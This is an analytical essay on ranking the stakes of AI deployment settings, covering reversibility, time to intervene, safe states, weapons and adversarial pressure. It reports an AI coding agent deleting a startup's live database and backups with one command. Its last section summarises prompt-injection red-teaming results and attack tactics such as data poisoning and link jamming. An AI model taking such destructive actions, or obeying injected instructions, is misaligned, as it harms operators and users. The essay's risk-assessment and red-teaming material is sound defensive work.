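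The Department of Homeland Security estimated six kinds of harm separately: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, social displacement, psychological distress, and environmental damage. It judged that combining them into one figure was not feasible, and gave low and high bounds with each best estimate. Most comparisons of AI settings need only deaths, serious injuries and economic costs, each to the nearest factor of ten, with a note on any other large harm. A setting that is worse on all three can be ranked higher without putting a dollar value on lives.

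A simpler method is to use a rating of the job that the AI system supports. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, classified agent tools this way with O*NET, a US database that scores occupations from 0 to 100 for the impact of their decisions. Stein treats a score below 50 as low stakes and one above 75 as high. This method can sort thousands of tools quickly and is a sensible first filter. But a tool that only drafts letters for a high-impact occupation could get a high rating, because the score describes the job and not the tool's access.

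### Worst case, worst credible case or expected case

Each scenario in the table follows one course of events, but a deployment setting could lead to many. These range from a failure that someone fixes in a minute to a disaster, so the assessor has to choose which to rate.

Scoring settings by their worst case wouldn't help rank them, because nearly all would score 100. A determined writer can connect almost any agent with internet access to human extinction. In one extinction scenario, an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and then hunts down the survivors with drones.

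The expected case, which the definition of stakes uses, is the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The probabilities of rare outcomes can decide the ranking, and they are hard to estimate. Suppose that 99 of every 100 failures of an agent that makes payments for a bank cost $1 million, and the other one costs $1 billion. The expected harm per failure is 0.99 × $1 million + 0.01 × $1 billion, or about $11 million. If every failure of an agent that runs a factory costs $50 million, the factory ranks higher. But if billion-dollar failures make up more than 4.9% of the bank's failures instead of 1%, the bank ranks higher, and few assessors could tell 1% from 5% for a kind of failure that has never happened. Historical records are a poor guide to such failures. The Department of Homeland Security warns that where it relied on them, it may have missed unlikely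 events with severe consequences, particularly technological accidents.

Assessors in aviation commonly rate the worst credible outcome, meaning the worst that one could reasonably expect during the system's life. This avoids both far-fetched scenarios and false precision, but someone has to decide how unlikely an outcome can be and still count as credible, and the method otherwise ignores probability. With a cut-off at one failure in 100, the bank ranks far above the factory, at $1 billion against $50 million, but moving the cut-off to one in 50 excludes the bank's disaster and puts the bank far below the factory.

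Expected harm is the right basis for ranking settings, but the worst credible case is a reasonable substitute when the probabilities are guesses. The two rankings agree more often than the example suggests, because rare disasters tend to account for most of the expected harm. The most important steps are to use the same cut-off for what counts as credible in every setting and to show whether ranking by expected harm would change the order.

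Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for focusing on the worst outcome. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so nobody can supply the probabilities needed to estimate expected harm. Shanahan thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle. He also thinks that study of some uses may justify prohibiting them outright, in which case they may not belong in the ranking.

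Shanahan is more worried about systems that play no part in launch orders. An image-recognition model that labels satellite pictures, or a language model that summarises intelligence, can influence what leaders believe about an enemy's intentions, and the leaders may not know that AI was involved. The worst credible case for such a tool has to include the decisions people make based on its output. Without a limit, this reasoning would make almost every military tool count as catastrophic, including the archive scanner, since someone might one day rely on a garbled document. A workable limit is to trace the output's effects only until someone checks it against an independent source.

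### Stopping, containing and restoring

"Undoing" a failure can mean stopping the AI system, stopping the harm already under way, or restoring what was lost. Persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, covers only the stopping. They compare it to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones up again. Reversibility concerns whether what was lost can be restored, so it needs a separate rating.

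| Failure | Stopping the system | Stopping the harm under way | Restoring what was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database that has a backup | Easy: withdraw its access | Possible: work from paper or a spare system | Nearly complete if the backup is intact and recent |
| An agent makes a mistaken trade | Easy: block the account | Difficult if other traders have begun to react | Partial: the exchange may cancel the trade |
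| An agent publishes a confidential file | Easy: withdraw its access | Difficult: readers may have made copies | Impossible |
| A weapon system attacks the wrong people | Possible before the next shot | Possible only in part, by treating the wounded | Impossible for the dead |

Persistence can't be used to measure reversibility. The weapon strike has low persistence because it does nearly all its harm at once, while the leak can go on doing harm for years, but neither can be undone.

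A deleted database can be hard to restore even when backups exist. In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the deletion took a single command and the outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so the command deleted both. The company began rebuilding its records by hand.

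Days later PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) explains that a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since given both routes the same 48 hours. This change to one setting at the hosting provider would let PocketOS undo the same command from the same model. However, no backup can undo the 30 hours without service.

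Exchange rules can make a trade reversible. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, but let trades at slightly less extreme prices stand. If an AI agent makes bad trades, an exchange may therefore cancel the worst ones and leave the owner with the losses from more modest errors.

According to Waghmare and Sufi (2026) in *Can You Undo It?*, an earlier state can be fully restored only if someone recorded it completely, whoever is acting has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A leak always fails the last condition because outsiders have seen the file. The owner of a leaked password can compensate by changing it, but nobody can change a patient's medical history.

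On this basis they divide agents' actions into five classes:

- R0, no effect: the action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- R1, restorable: the agent can put the earlier state back exactly.
- R2, compensable: a known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost.
- R3, hard to recover: recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access rights and physical conditions belong here.
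- R4, irreversible: disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate.

Their software puts any action it doesn't recognise into R4, which is also a sensible default for an assessor who doesn't know what an agent's tools can do.

Their experiments show that undoing an agent's action can itself do damage. They let an agent edit a file, had someone else make a later change, and then restored the saved copy. Restoring the whole file erased the later change every time. A method that merged the two versions kept the later change when it was in a different paragraph, and left the decision to a person when both changes were on the same line. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added since, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

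These were small tests on artificial files, but the same problem can occur in real systems. If a hospital finds after three days that an agent has corrupted its records, restoring the last good copy means losing three days of genuine entries or sorting through them by hand. A failure that staff could easily reverse within an hour may be hard to reverse a week later. A reversibility rating should therefore specify how soon after the failure it applies.

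Researchers don't agree on whether reversibility is a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or prohibitively costly, and gives each task a "reversibility ratio" that depends on its tools and is known before the agent starts. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, one that can only be compensated for loses weight according to what the compensation fails to repair, and an external side effect scores 0. Graded scores suit a ranking better because most of what companies do is neither perfectly reversible nor permanent. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments also make a ratio based on tools alone harder to defend, because the same command was reversible or not depending on what had happened around it.

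Assessors can easily count the same thing twice when they rate severity and reversibility, for example by subtracting what a backup would save from the severity rating and then giving a good reversibility rating because of the same backup. It is cleaner to rate severity as the harm before any restoration, and then rate how much of it people could restore, how quickly and at what cost. For PocketOS, severity would cover the lost records and the outage, while reversibility would be high for the records and zero for the outage.

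### How often agents do things that cannot be undone

The largest measurement so far is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers 998,481 tool calls, the single actions an agent takes through software, from customers who use Anthropic's Claude models through its programming interface. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

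That is more reassuring about a single action than about a whole task, because an agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action 55% of the time. In reality the actions are not independent. Agents that send emails send many, and agents that edit code may send none, so the average describes neither kind well.

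Most of the limits Anthropic lists make the figure a weak guide to high-stakes settings. Claude classified the actions one at a time, and privacy rules kept Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Sampling by action gives extra weight to long coding jobs with many small file edits, and software engineering made up nearly half of the total. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic could not tell real actions from tests either. For example, one group of actions consisted of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, with a high average score for autonomy (7.7 out of 10) and a low one for risk (2.2), but Anthropic did not know whether the trades went through.

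Waghmare and Sufi examined 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to other software, and labelled 115 of them (21.5%) irreversible. Among tools that change something, the share is 57%. The labels are drafts made with AI help. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, also with AI help, 75 ratings matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were milder.

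The 21.5% and the 0.8% don't conflict, because a coding agent may read and edit files a thousand times for every message it sends. For rating stakes, the tools an agent has matter more than how it usually uses them, because in a control failure the agent departs from its usual pattern. An agent with permission to delete customers' accounts should be ranked as able to do so, even if it never has.

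Agents are also getting more tools that can change things. Stein followed 177,436 public tools from November 2024 to February 2026 and found that tools which change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein measured use by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions grew quickly. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These can't be labelled reversible or irreversible in advance, because that depends on where the agent clicks.

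### The value of keeping a choice open

Permanent harm deserves more weight than its size alone suggests, because it also takes away the chance to decide again. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) developed this idea in economics, using decisions such as whether to build on wild land. If people leave the land alone this year, they can still build next year, when they may know more about what it is worth, but if they build now, they can't undo it. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value. Henry showed that a planner who replaces the uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too readily.

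Suppose an AI deployment brings a benefit of 10 but has a one-in-ten chance of also doing permanent harm of 150. Deploying now has an expected value of 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −5, so operators who consider only the expected harms and benefits would never deploy. But if a year of testing would show for certain whether the harm would occur, they could test first and deploy only if the tests found no problem. They would then gain 10 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 before subtracting the loss from the delay. Once the option to learn is included, waiting is the better choice as long as that loss is less than 9.

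Waiting can also be the better choice when deploying now is worthwhile. With a harm of 50, deploying now is worth 5 and learning first is worth 9, so waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 4. If the operators could repair the same harm for 20, deploying now would be worth 8, and waiting would be better only if the delay lost less than 1. So if two settings have equal losses on the day of the failure but only one loss is permanent, the setting with the permanent loss should rank higher.

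This depends on being able to learn without deploying. If the tests caught the problem only 80% of the time, with no false alarms, learning first would be worth 6.2. If they caught it less than about 36% of the time, never deploying would be better than testing and then deploying.

Operators often suggest a pilot to learn how a deployment will go. Suppose they deploy at a tenth of full scale and the harm shrinks in proportion. If all goes well they expand and gain 10 in total, and if it goes badly they gain 1 and lose 15, so the pilot is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 − 15) = 7.6. This assumption holds for an agent that approves refunds, where a tenth of the customers means a tenth of the damage. It fails for harm that doesn't shrink with the pilot, such as the leak of a secret that every copy of the agent can read. The pilot then risks the full loss of 150 from the first day and is worth −5.9,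 slightly worse than deploying everywhere at once.

Waiting can also do permanent harm, which the original example of wild land leaves out. If a hospital spends a year testing an agent that would have caught missed diagnoses, that year's deaths from those missed diagnoses are as irreversible as any the agent might have caused, and they should be counted as harm from the delay.

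## How fast harm builds up and how much time is left to intervene

Permanent harm matters much less if people can stop a failure while the damage is still small. Whether they can depends on how long the harm takes to build up and how long people take to respond, both counted from the moment the failure begins:

time margin = time until harm becomes serious − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

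People can regain control in time only if the margin, the time until harm occurs minus the time needed to respond, is positive. Suppose an agent that runs a cold store for vaccines turns off the cooling by mistake, and the vaccines spoil after 60 minutes. If the guard sees the alarm after 10 minutes, takes 15 minutes to work out what is wrong and needs 10 minutes to restart the cooling, the margin is 25 minutes. If the only person who can restart it lives an hour away, the margin is −35 minutes, even though the vaccines still take 60 minutes to spoil.

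The margin also depends on what counts as serious harm, so an assessor should use the same threshold for every setting. Response times should assume that a competent person is on duty and watching. How often that is true should affect only the rating for timely correction, or the assessor would count it twice.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. The software did not use AI, but like an AI agent it acted continuously, without anyone approving its individual actions. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, describes the accident in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

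In the days before Knight's trading failure, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight order servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth still held a routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and never retested the routine. The eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders for them after they were filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, though press reports usually give $440 million.

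Knight's staff had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff quickly noticed that something was wrong because they saw a large position building up in one account.

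Deciding what to do took far longer. The monitoring tool did not show the limits for each account and lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight also had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made Power Peg start on those as well.

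Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If $100 million counts as serious, Knight had about ten minutes to stop it and took 45, a margin of −35 minutes. This assumes that the loss grew evenly, which it probably did not, but no reasonable correction would make the margin positive.

Software could have responded in time. The account had a $2 million limit, and at the average pace the unwanted positions would have passed it in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

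### What markets changed

Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, which had already required brokers since 2011 to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set financial limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, recommends that brokers consider controls including one that halts a system when the system itself behaves abnormally.

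US exchanges began phasing in price bands in April 2013. The bands block trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators had approved them two months before Knight's accident, in response to the flash crash of 2010. The bands would probably have interrupted only part of Knight's trading, because according to the SEC's order, Knight helped to move the price by more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks. Exchanges also began to offer brokers "kill switches" that cut off a firm's orders. In 2018 the EU made a similar function compulsory for algorithmic trading firms, along with monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds.

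These measures let software decide when to stop, or at least let a person stop the system in one step. They suit markets because a broker can stop trading without hurting anyone.

### Complexity, coupling and safe states

Knight's staff could not see how the parts of their system were affecting each other, and the system kept running while they worked it out. Charles Perrow named these two problems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which Apollo Research's second mark of a high-stakes setting draws on. In a system with "interactive complexity", parts can affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see at the time. In a system with "tight coupling", each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, with too little slack for operators to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, a dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a nuclear power station is both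 complex and tightly coupled.

Tight coupling shortens the time until harm is serious, and complexity lengthens the time people need to notice and decide. Perrow argued that some accidents are bound to happen in systems with both properties, however careful people are. He also pointed out that the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling requires people to carry out rehearsed responses at once. Knight's technicians were free to investigate, but they needed a rehearsed order to disconnect.

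Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues disputed the claim that accidents are unavoidable. They studied US aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled, and found very few serious accidents, which they credited to training, back-ups and a habit of reporting mistakes. Knight's case gives each side some support. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. But in October 2011 another Knight system had lost nearly $7.5 million because it kept using test data when the market opened, and Knight had fixed only that fault. The dispute is mostly about how often accidents happen, which a ranking by stakes leaves out, so Perrow's two properties are useful for rating speed whichever side is right.

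The margin also depends on whether the system has a safe state, meaning people can stop it without the stop itself doing harm. Knight had one, since it could have disconnected at any moment. It would still have had to sell the positions it had built up, but they would have stopped growing.

An aircraft in flight has no safe state to stop in until it lands. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security think tank, describes two cases in which the danger came from automation stopping. In 2009, the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots, who suddenly had to fly it by hand, misread its behaviour and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. In the other case, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the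 international date line and nearly crashed.

A ship under attack may be hit by a real missile if it holds its fire to check a target. In December 2024, after Yemen's Houthi movement had been firing missiles at the US Navy for months, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook American fighter jets for incoming missiles. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship fired at two jets within about a minute and hit one. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The crew made this mistake, not an AI system, but people supervising an AI system in charge of the same missiles would face the same risk if they paused it to check.

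Operators can lose a safe state after building it into a system. For the electricity company's switching agent, the safe state is to leave every switch as it is and hand the network to human dispatchers. That works only while the company employs enough dispatchers who still know the job. If it dismisses them to save money, the stakes rise even though the agent has not changed. The time needed to reach the safe state is also part of the time needed to intervene, so an immediate stop button is little use if the dispatchers need two hours to get to the control room.

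### How much a failing weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre's report defines a system's "damage potential" as the amount of damage it could do, if it failed, before a human operator could correct it. This depends on the inherent hazard of the system's task and environment, and on the time from failure to correction. For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of attacks, the weapon's range and the amount of ammunition it carries ("magazine depth"). An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

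The time to correction depends on the type of control. A semi-autonomous weapon stops after each attack and waits for a person's approval, while a supervised one continues unless a person intervenes. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can step in until the mission is over. Suppose a drone carries 12 missiles, fires one every 10 seconds and begins to attack the wrong vehicles:

| Type of control | Wrong attacks |
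|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous; the operator sees the first mistake and refuses the next attack | 1 |
| Supervised; the order to stop takes effect after 55 seconds | 6 |
| Supervised; the order to stop takes effect after three minutes | 12 |
| Fully autonomous | 12 |

In the third row, the supervisor can't prevent any of the attacks, because the drone runs out of missiles before the order arrives. Scharre describes the same problem in self-driving cars. At motorway speed in dense traffic, an inattentive driver who can grab the steering wheel has only "the illusion of control". Scharre also notes that the first row has a single wrong attack only if the operator has enough information to judge each attack. An operator who approves everything would let the drone fire all 12 missiles.

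Damage potential leaves out the probability of failure, so it comes close to the definition of stakes. It also keeps rising with the amount of harm, unlike the car and military classes. Scharre adds that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every weapon of the same type, so a military should add up the damage potential of all the weapons of that type in use at once.

The measure works less well for harm that continues after the weapon has stopped. Scharre lists unintended escalation among the possible results of a failure, but the number of missiles on a drone does not show whether one of them will start a war. The measure also does not work for unarmed systems that only give people information, although these systems can lead to the use of force too.

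### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military describing a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst with Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), relaying CNN's account, reports that the chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

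The US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to CNN's story as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, and found that AI had produced it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

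This account comes entirely from anonymous sources who spoke only to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government system, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The broad outline is credible because several people described the preparations, but the phrase about a war is one person's judgement.

The last human check worked and nobody boarded the ship, but the earlier checks failed. The analyst passed on the chatbot's answer, and the officers who received the report began planning an operation based on it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers normally take that format as a sign that colleagues have checked the contents, but software could now produce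 it in seconds. Schuler also reports CNN's finding that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI systems produce.

The published accounts do not explain why officials made the last check, so the episode gives little reason to expect that they would do so next time. They had time to check because the crews and aircraft needed to board a ship take time to prepare. If the same report had gone to people planning a missile strike, there could have been much less time to check it.

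The episode may not have been a control failure. According to Ynet, CNN distinguishes AI "going out of control" from people making momentous decisions on false information, and puts this episode in the second group. There is a good case for that, since the chatbot answered a question and had no permission to send a report or an aircraft. An analyst who misread a cargo list without using AI could have set off the same preparations, and analysts made such mistakes long before chatbots existed.

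On the other hand, a simple script that copied the chatbot's answer into the report system would apparently have sent out the same false report. A person whose step a script could replace is not exercising control over that step, whatever the official procedure. So it makes sense to treat the chatbot and the reporting channel as one system, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues do when they analyse whole organisations. That system acted on a serious error that nobody stopped at once, which makes the episode a control failure. It was hardly a loss of control, since officials could still cancel the operation and did. If the analyst turned out to have checked the answer carefully and been misled anyway, the episode would be closer to an ordinary intelligence mistake.

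When ranking a setting, a description of how the AI is used matters more than the label. In the near-miss, AI was used to draft reports that commanders act on, and nobody checked the false finding until aircraft were in the air. The worst credible outcome in that setting includes an armed clash between the US and China, but an assessor who rated it as "a chatbot for analysts" would probably put the stakes low.

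### Slow failures

Total harm depends on how quickly damage accumulates and how long it continues. Faster failures leave people less time to respond, but slow ones can continue for a very long time. Suppose an agent that pays out benefits gives a million people $40 a month too little. The loss grows by about $900 a minute, some 11,000 times more slowly than Knight Capital's, but if nobody notices, it passes Knight's $460 million in less than a year.

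Fast failures are often easy to notice. Knight's staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, whereas an underpayment of $40 is easy to miss among ordinary changes in people's benefits, and those who do complain may find that officials trust the software. Something similar happened in Britain, where between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on the Post Office's faulty accounting software, Horizon. Each error appeared as a shortfall in a single branch, and the Post Office insisted for years that the software was reliable. The people with the power to stop the harm had plenty of time to intervene but did not.

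Fast harm isn't always easy to see, though. An agent can copy a confidential file to an outsider in a second without anyone noticing for months. A fast, hidden failure like this is worse than a fast, obvious one or a slow, hidden one. The criterion of timely correction covers how long failures go unnoticed.

Some errors go a long time without doing harm, then do it very quickly. Power Peg had been faulty since 2005 but did no harm until 2012, when it did all of it in 45 minutes. In late February 2026, a US missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange information. The note, which existed before the strike, identified the building as a school.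 For hidden errors like this, an assessor should work out how much time there is to find the error before it has any effect, and how much there is to stop the harm once it begins. After a missile launch there is almost no time to intervene, so almost all the protection has to come from finding the error beforehand.

Speed is best rated by what could still stop the harm, rather than by how fast the system works:

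| Rating | What can stop a failure before the harm is serious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A routine review within days or weeks | Agent that underpays benefits |
| Moderate | Staff on duty, within minutes or hours | Agent that cools a vaccine store, with a technician on site |
| High | Only an automatic stop, followed by a safe state | Agent that trades shares |
| Very high | Nothing, because the harm is too fast or there is no safe state | Agent that launches a ship's missiles |

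The benefits agent's low rating for speed is correct, but its poor chance of being corrected in time has to count against it separately. Operators can also lower a setting's rating by adding a delay. Railway did this after the PocketOS deletion, with an undo period that extended the time before permanent loss from seconds to 48 hours.

The response times behind a rating should come from drills, because operators usually base their own estimates on a good day, when the right person is at a desk. Knight Capital's staff, for example, would probably have said beforehand that they could disconnect a faulty program within a few minutes. A company can test its response time by triggering a harmless fault at three in the morning, without warning the people on duty, and timing how long they take to reach the safe state.

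## Pressure from adversaries

A night-time drill measures how fast people respond when nobody is working against them. An adversary may silence the alarm before attacking, or wait until the only technician is on holiday.

### Searching for a rare fault

If an AI system mishandles one input in a thousand, a single request has a 0.1% chance of hitting the fault. For someone who can try many independent inputs, the chance is much higher:

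chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent try has a 0.1% chance of finding a fault, a thousand tries have about a 63% chance of finding it, and three thousand have about a 95% chance. If the developers halve the chance per try, a thousand tries succeed only 39% of the time, but an adversary can get back to 63% by making two thousand.

Ordinary users send thousands of inputs, so they will also run into rare faults, but a user who hits one by accident gets one bad result and moves on. An adversary saves the input and reuses it wherever it does the most harm, so a system that used to fail once in a thousand times may now fail almost every time. Adversaries who can buy or download the same model can also search for such inputs in private, where the operators see none of the failed attempts.

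Repeated attacks on an AI system are not fully independent. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published by The Decoder, reports the security firm Gray Swan's tests of strong attacks on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The actual rates were probably lower because some tasks are easy to attack while others resist however often the attacker tries. A formula that assumes independence therefore overstates the chance that repeated attempts succeed against one well-defended task, but an attacker who can choose among many tasks will target the weak ones.

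### What opponents do to an AI system

Opponents can deceive a system through its inputs, for example with false sensor readings, forged documents or instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. They can also corrupt the records it works from or the material its developers train it on. Corrupted data is hard to notice because the system does what it should with the wrong facts. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), by a US Navy officer, lists further threats that Congress named in the defence law for 2026, including tampering with the model itself and attacking the companies that supply it.

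Opponents can also cut communications. If they jam the link to a supervised drone, nobody can order it to stop, and it becomes a fully autonomous weapon for the rest of its mission. Designers can make the drone hold its fire when the link fails, but then opponents can disarm it by jamming. Designers have to decide beforehand which outcome is less bad.

Adversaries also target the people who supervise a system. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that opponents with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. A supervisor who has seen several forged alarms will check the next real one before acting, which delays the response.

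### How often agents give way

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4%, and that attackers got every model to perform every forbidden behaviour. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they talked to the agent directly and in 27.1% when they attacked through outside content that the agent read. When the organisers replayed a selection of the best attacks, most agents broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

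*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition covering 13 newer models, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models may have improved between the two competitions despite the similar totals, because in most of the later scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to provoke, both of which real attackers usually have to guess.

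The newest figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model. When Gray Swan replayed 1,804 known attacks against it, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The chance was 9.2% for the best rival model and between 24% and 53% for most rivals. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports tests in which Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained on the test tasks. Another test, of web browsing, reused attacks that people had developed against an older Claude model.

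| Claude Fable 5.1 at work on | Extra safeguards | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, strongest attacker | Off | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, strongest attacker | On | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 0.07% (2 of 2,800) | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | Off | 2.6% (29 of 1,100) | 10 of 110 |
| Browsing the web | On | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 110 |

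In coding, the extra safeguards cut the success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters, but with 200 attempts per task the attacker still succeeded in 36 tasks, compared with 38 without them. The coding rates are high partly because Anthropic's filters had passed many requests to an older model. All the successes without the extra safeguards came from that model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

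Attack success rates for the same kind of work can also change sharply from one model to the next. VentureBeat reports the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Attackers failed in all 200 coding attempts, but when the agent worked through a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. The attackers and tasks differed between the tests, so the figures do not measure progress, but they are a good reason not to assign a fixed attack success rate to a setting.

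An AI system that resists every attack in a test may still fail against a persistent adversary. If 1,100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.27% per attempt (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, there is about a 93% chance that at least one of 1,000 new attempts would succeed. After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought that training against such attacks was working, but still advised against using agents where an attack could do irreversible damage.

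### How an opponent makes a failure worse

All these rates measure how likely a failure is, so they count towards risk. Pressure affects the stakes when an opponent makes a given failure more harmful, either by choosing when it happens or by obstructing recovery.

In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent false transfer orders on a Thursday night, just before the Bangladeshi weekend. They also disabled the printer that recorded transfers, and they got away with $81 million. No AI was involved, but the same tactics would work against an agent that makes payments.

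The vaccine store shows how much an attack's timing can matter. If the store holds $2 million of vaccine one week in ten and $200,000 the rest of the time, a random cooling failure puts $380,000 at risk on average. An opponent who knows the delivery dates waits until the store is full and puts $2 million at risk, more than five times as much.

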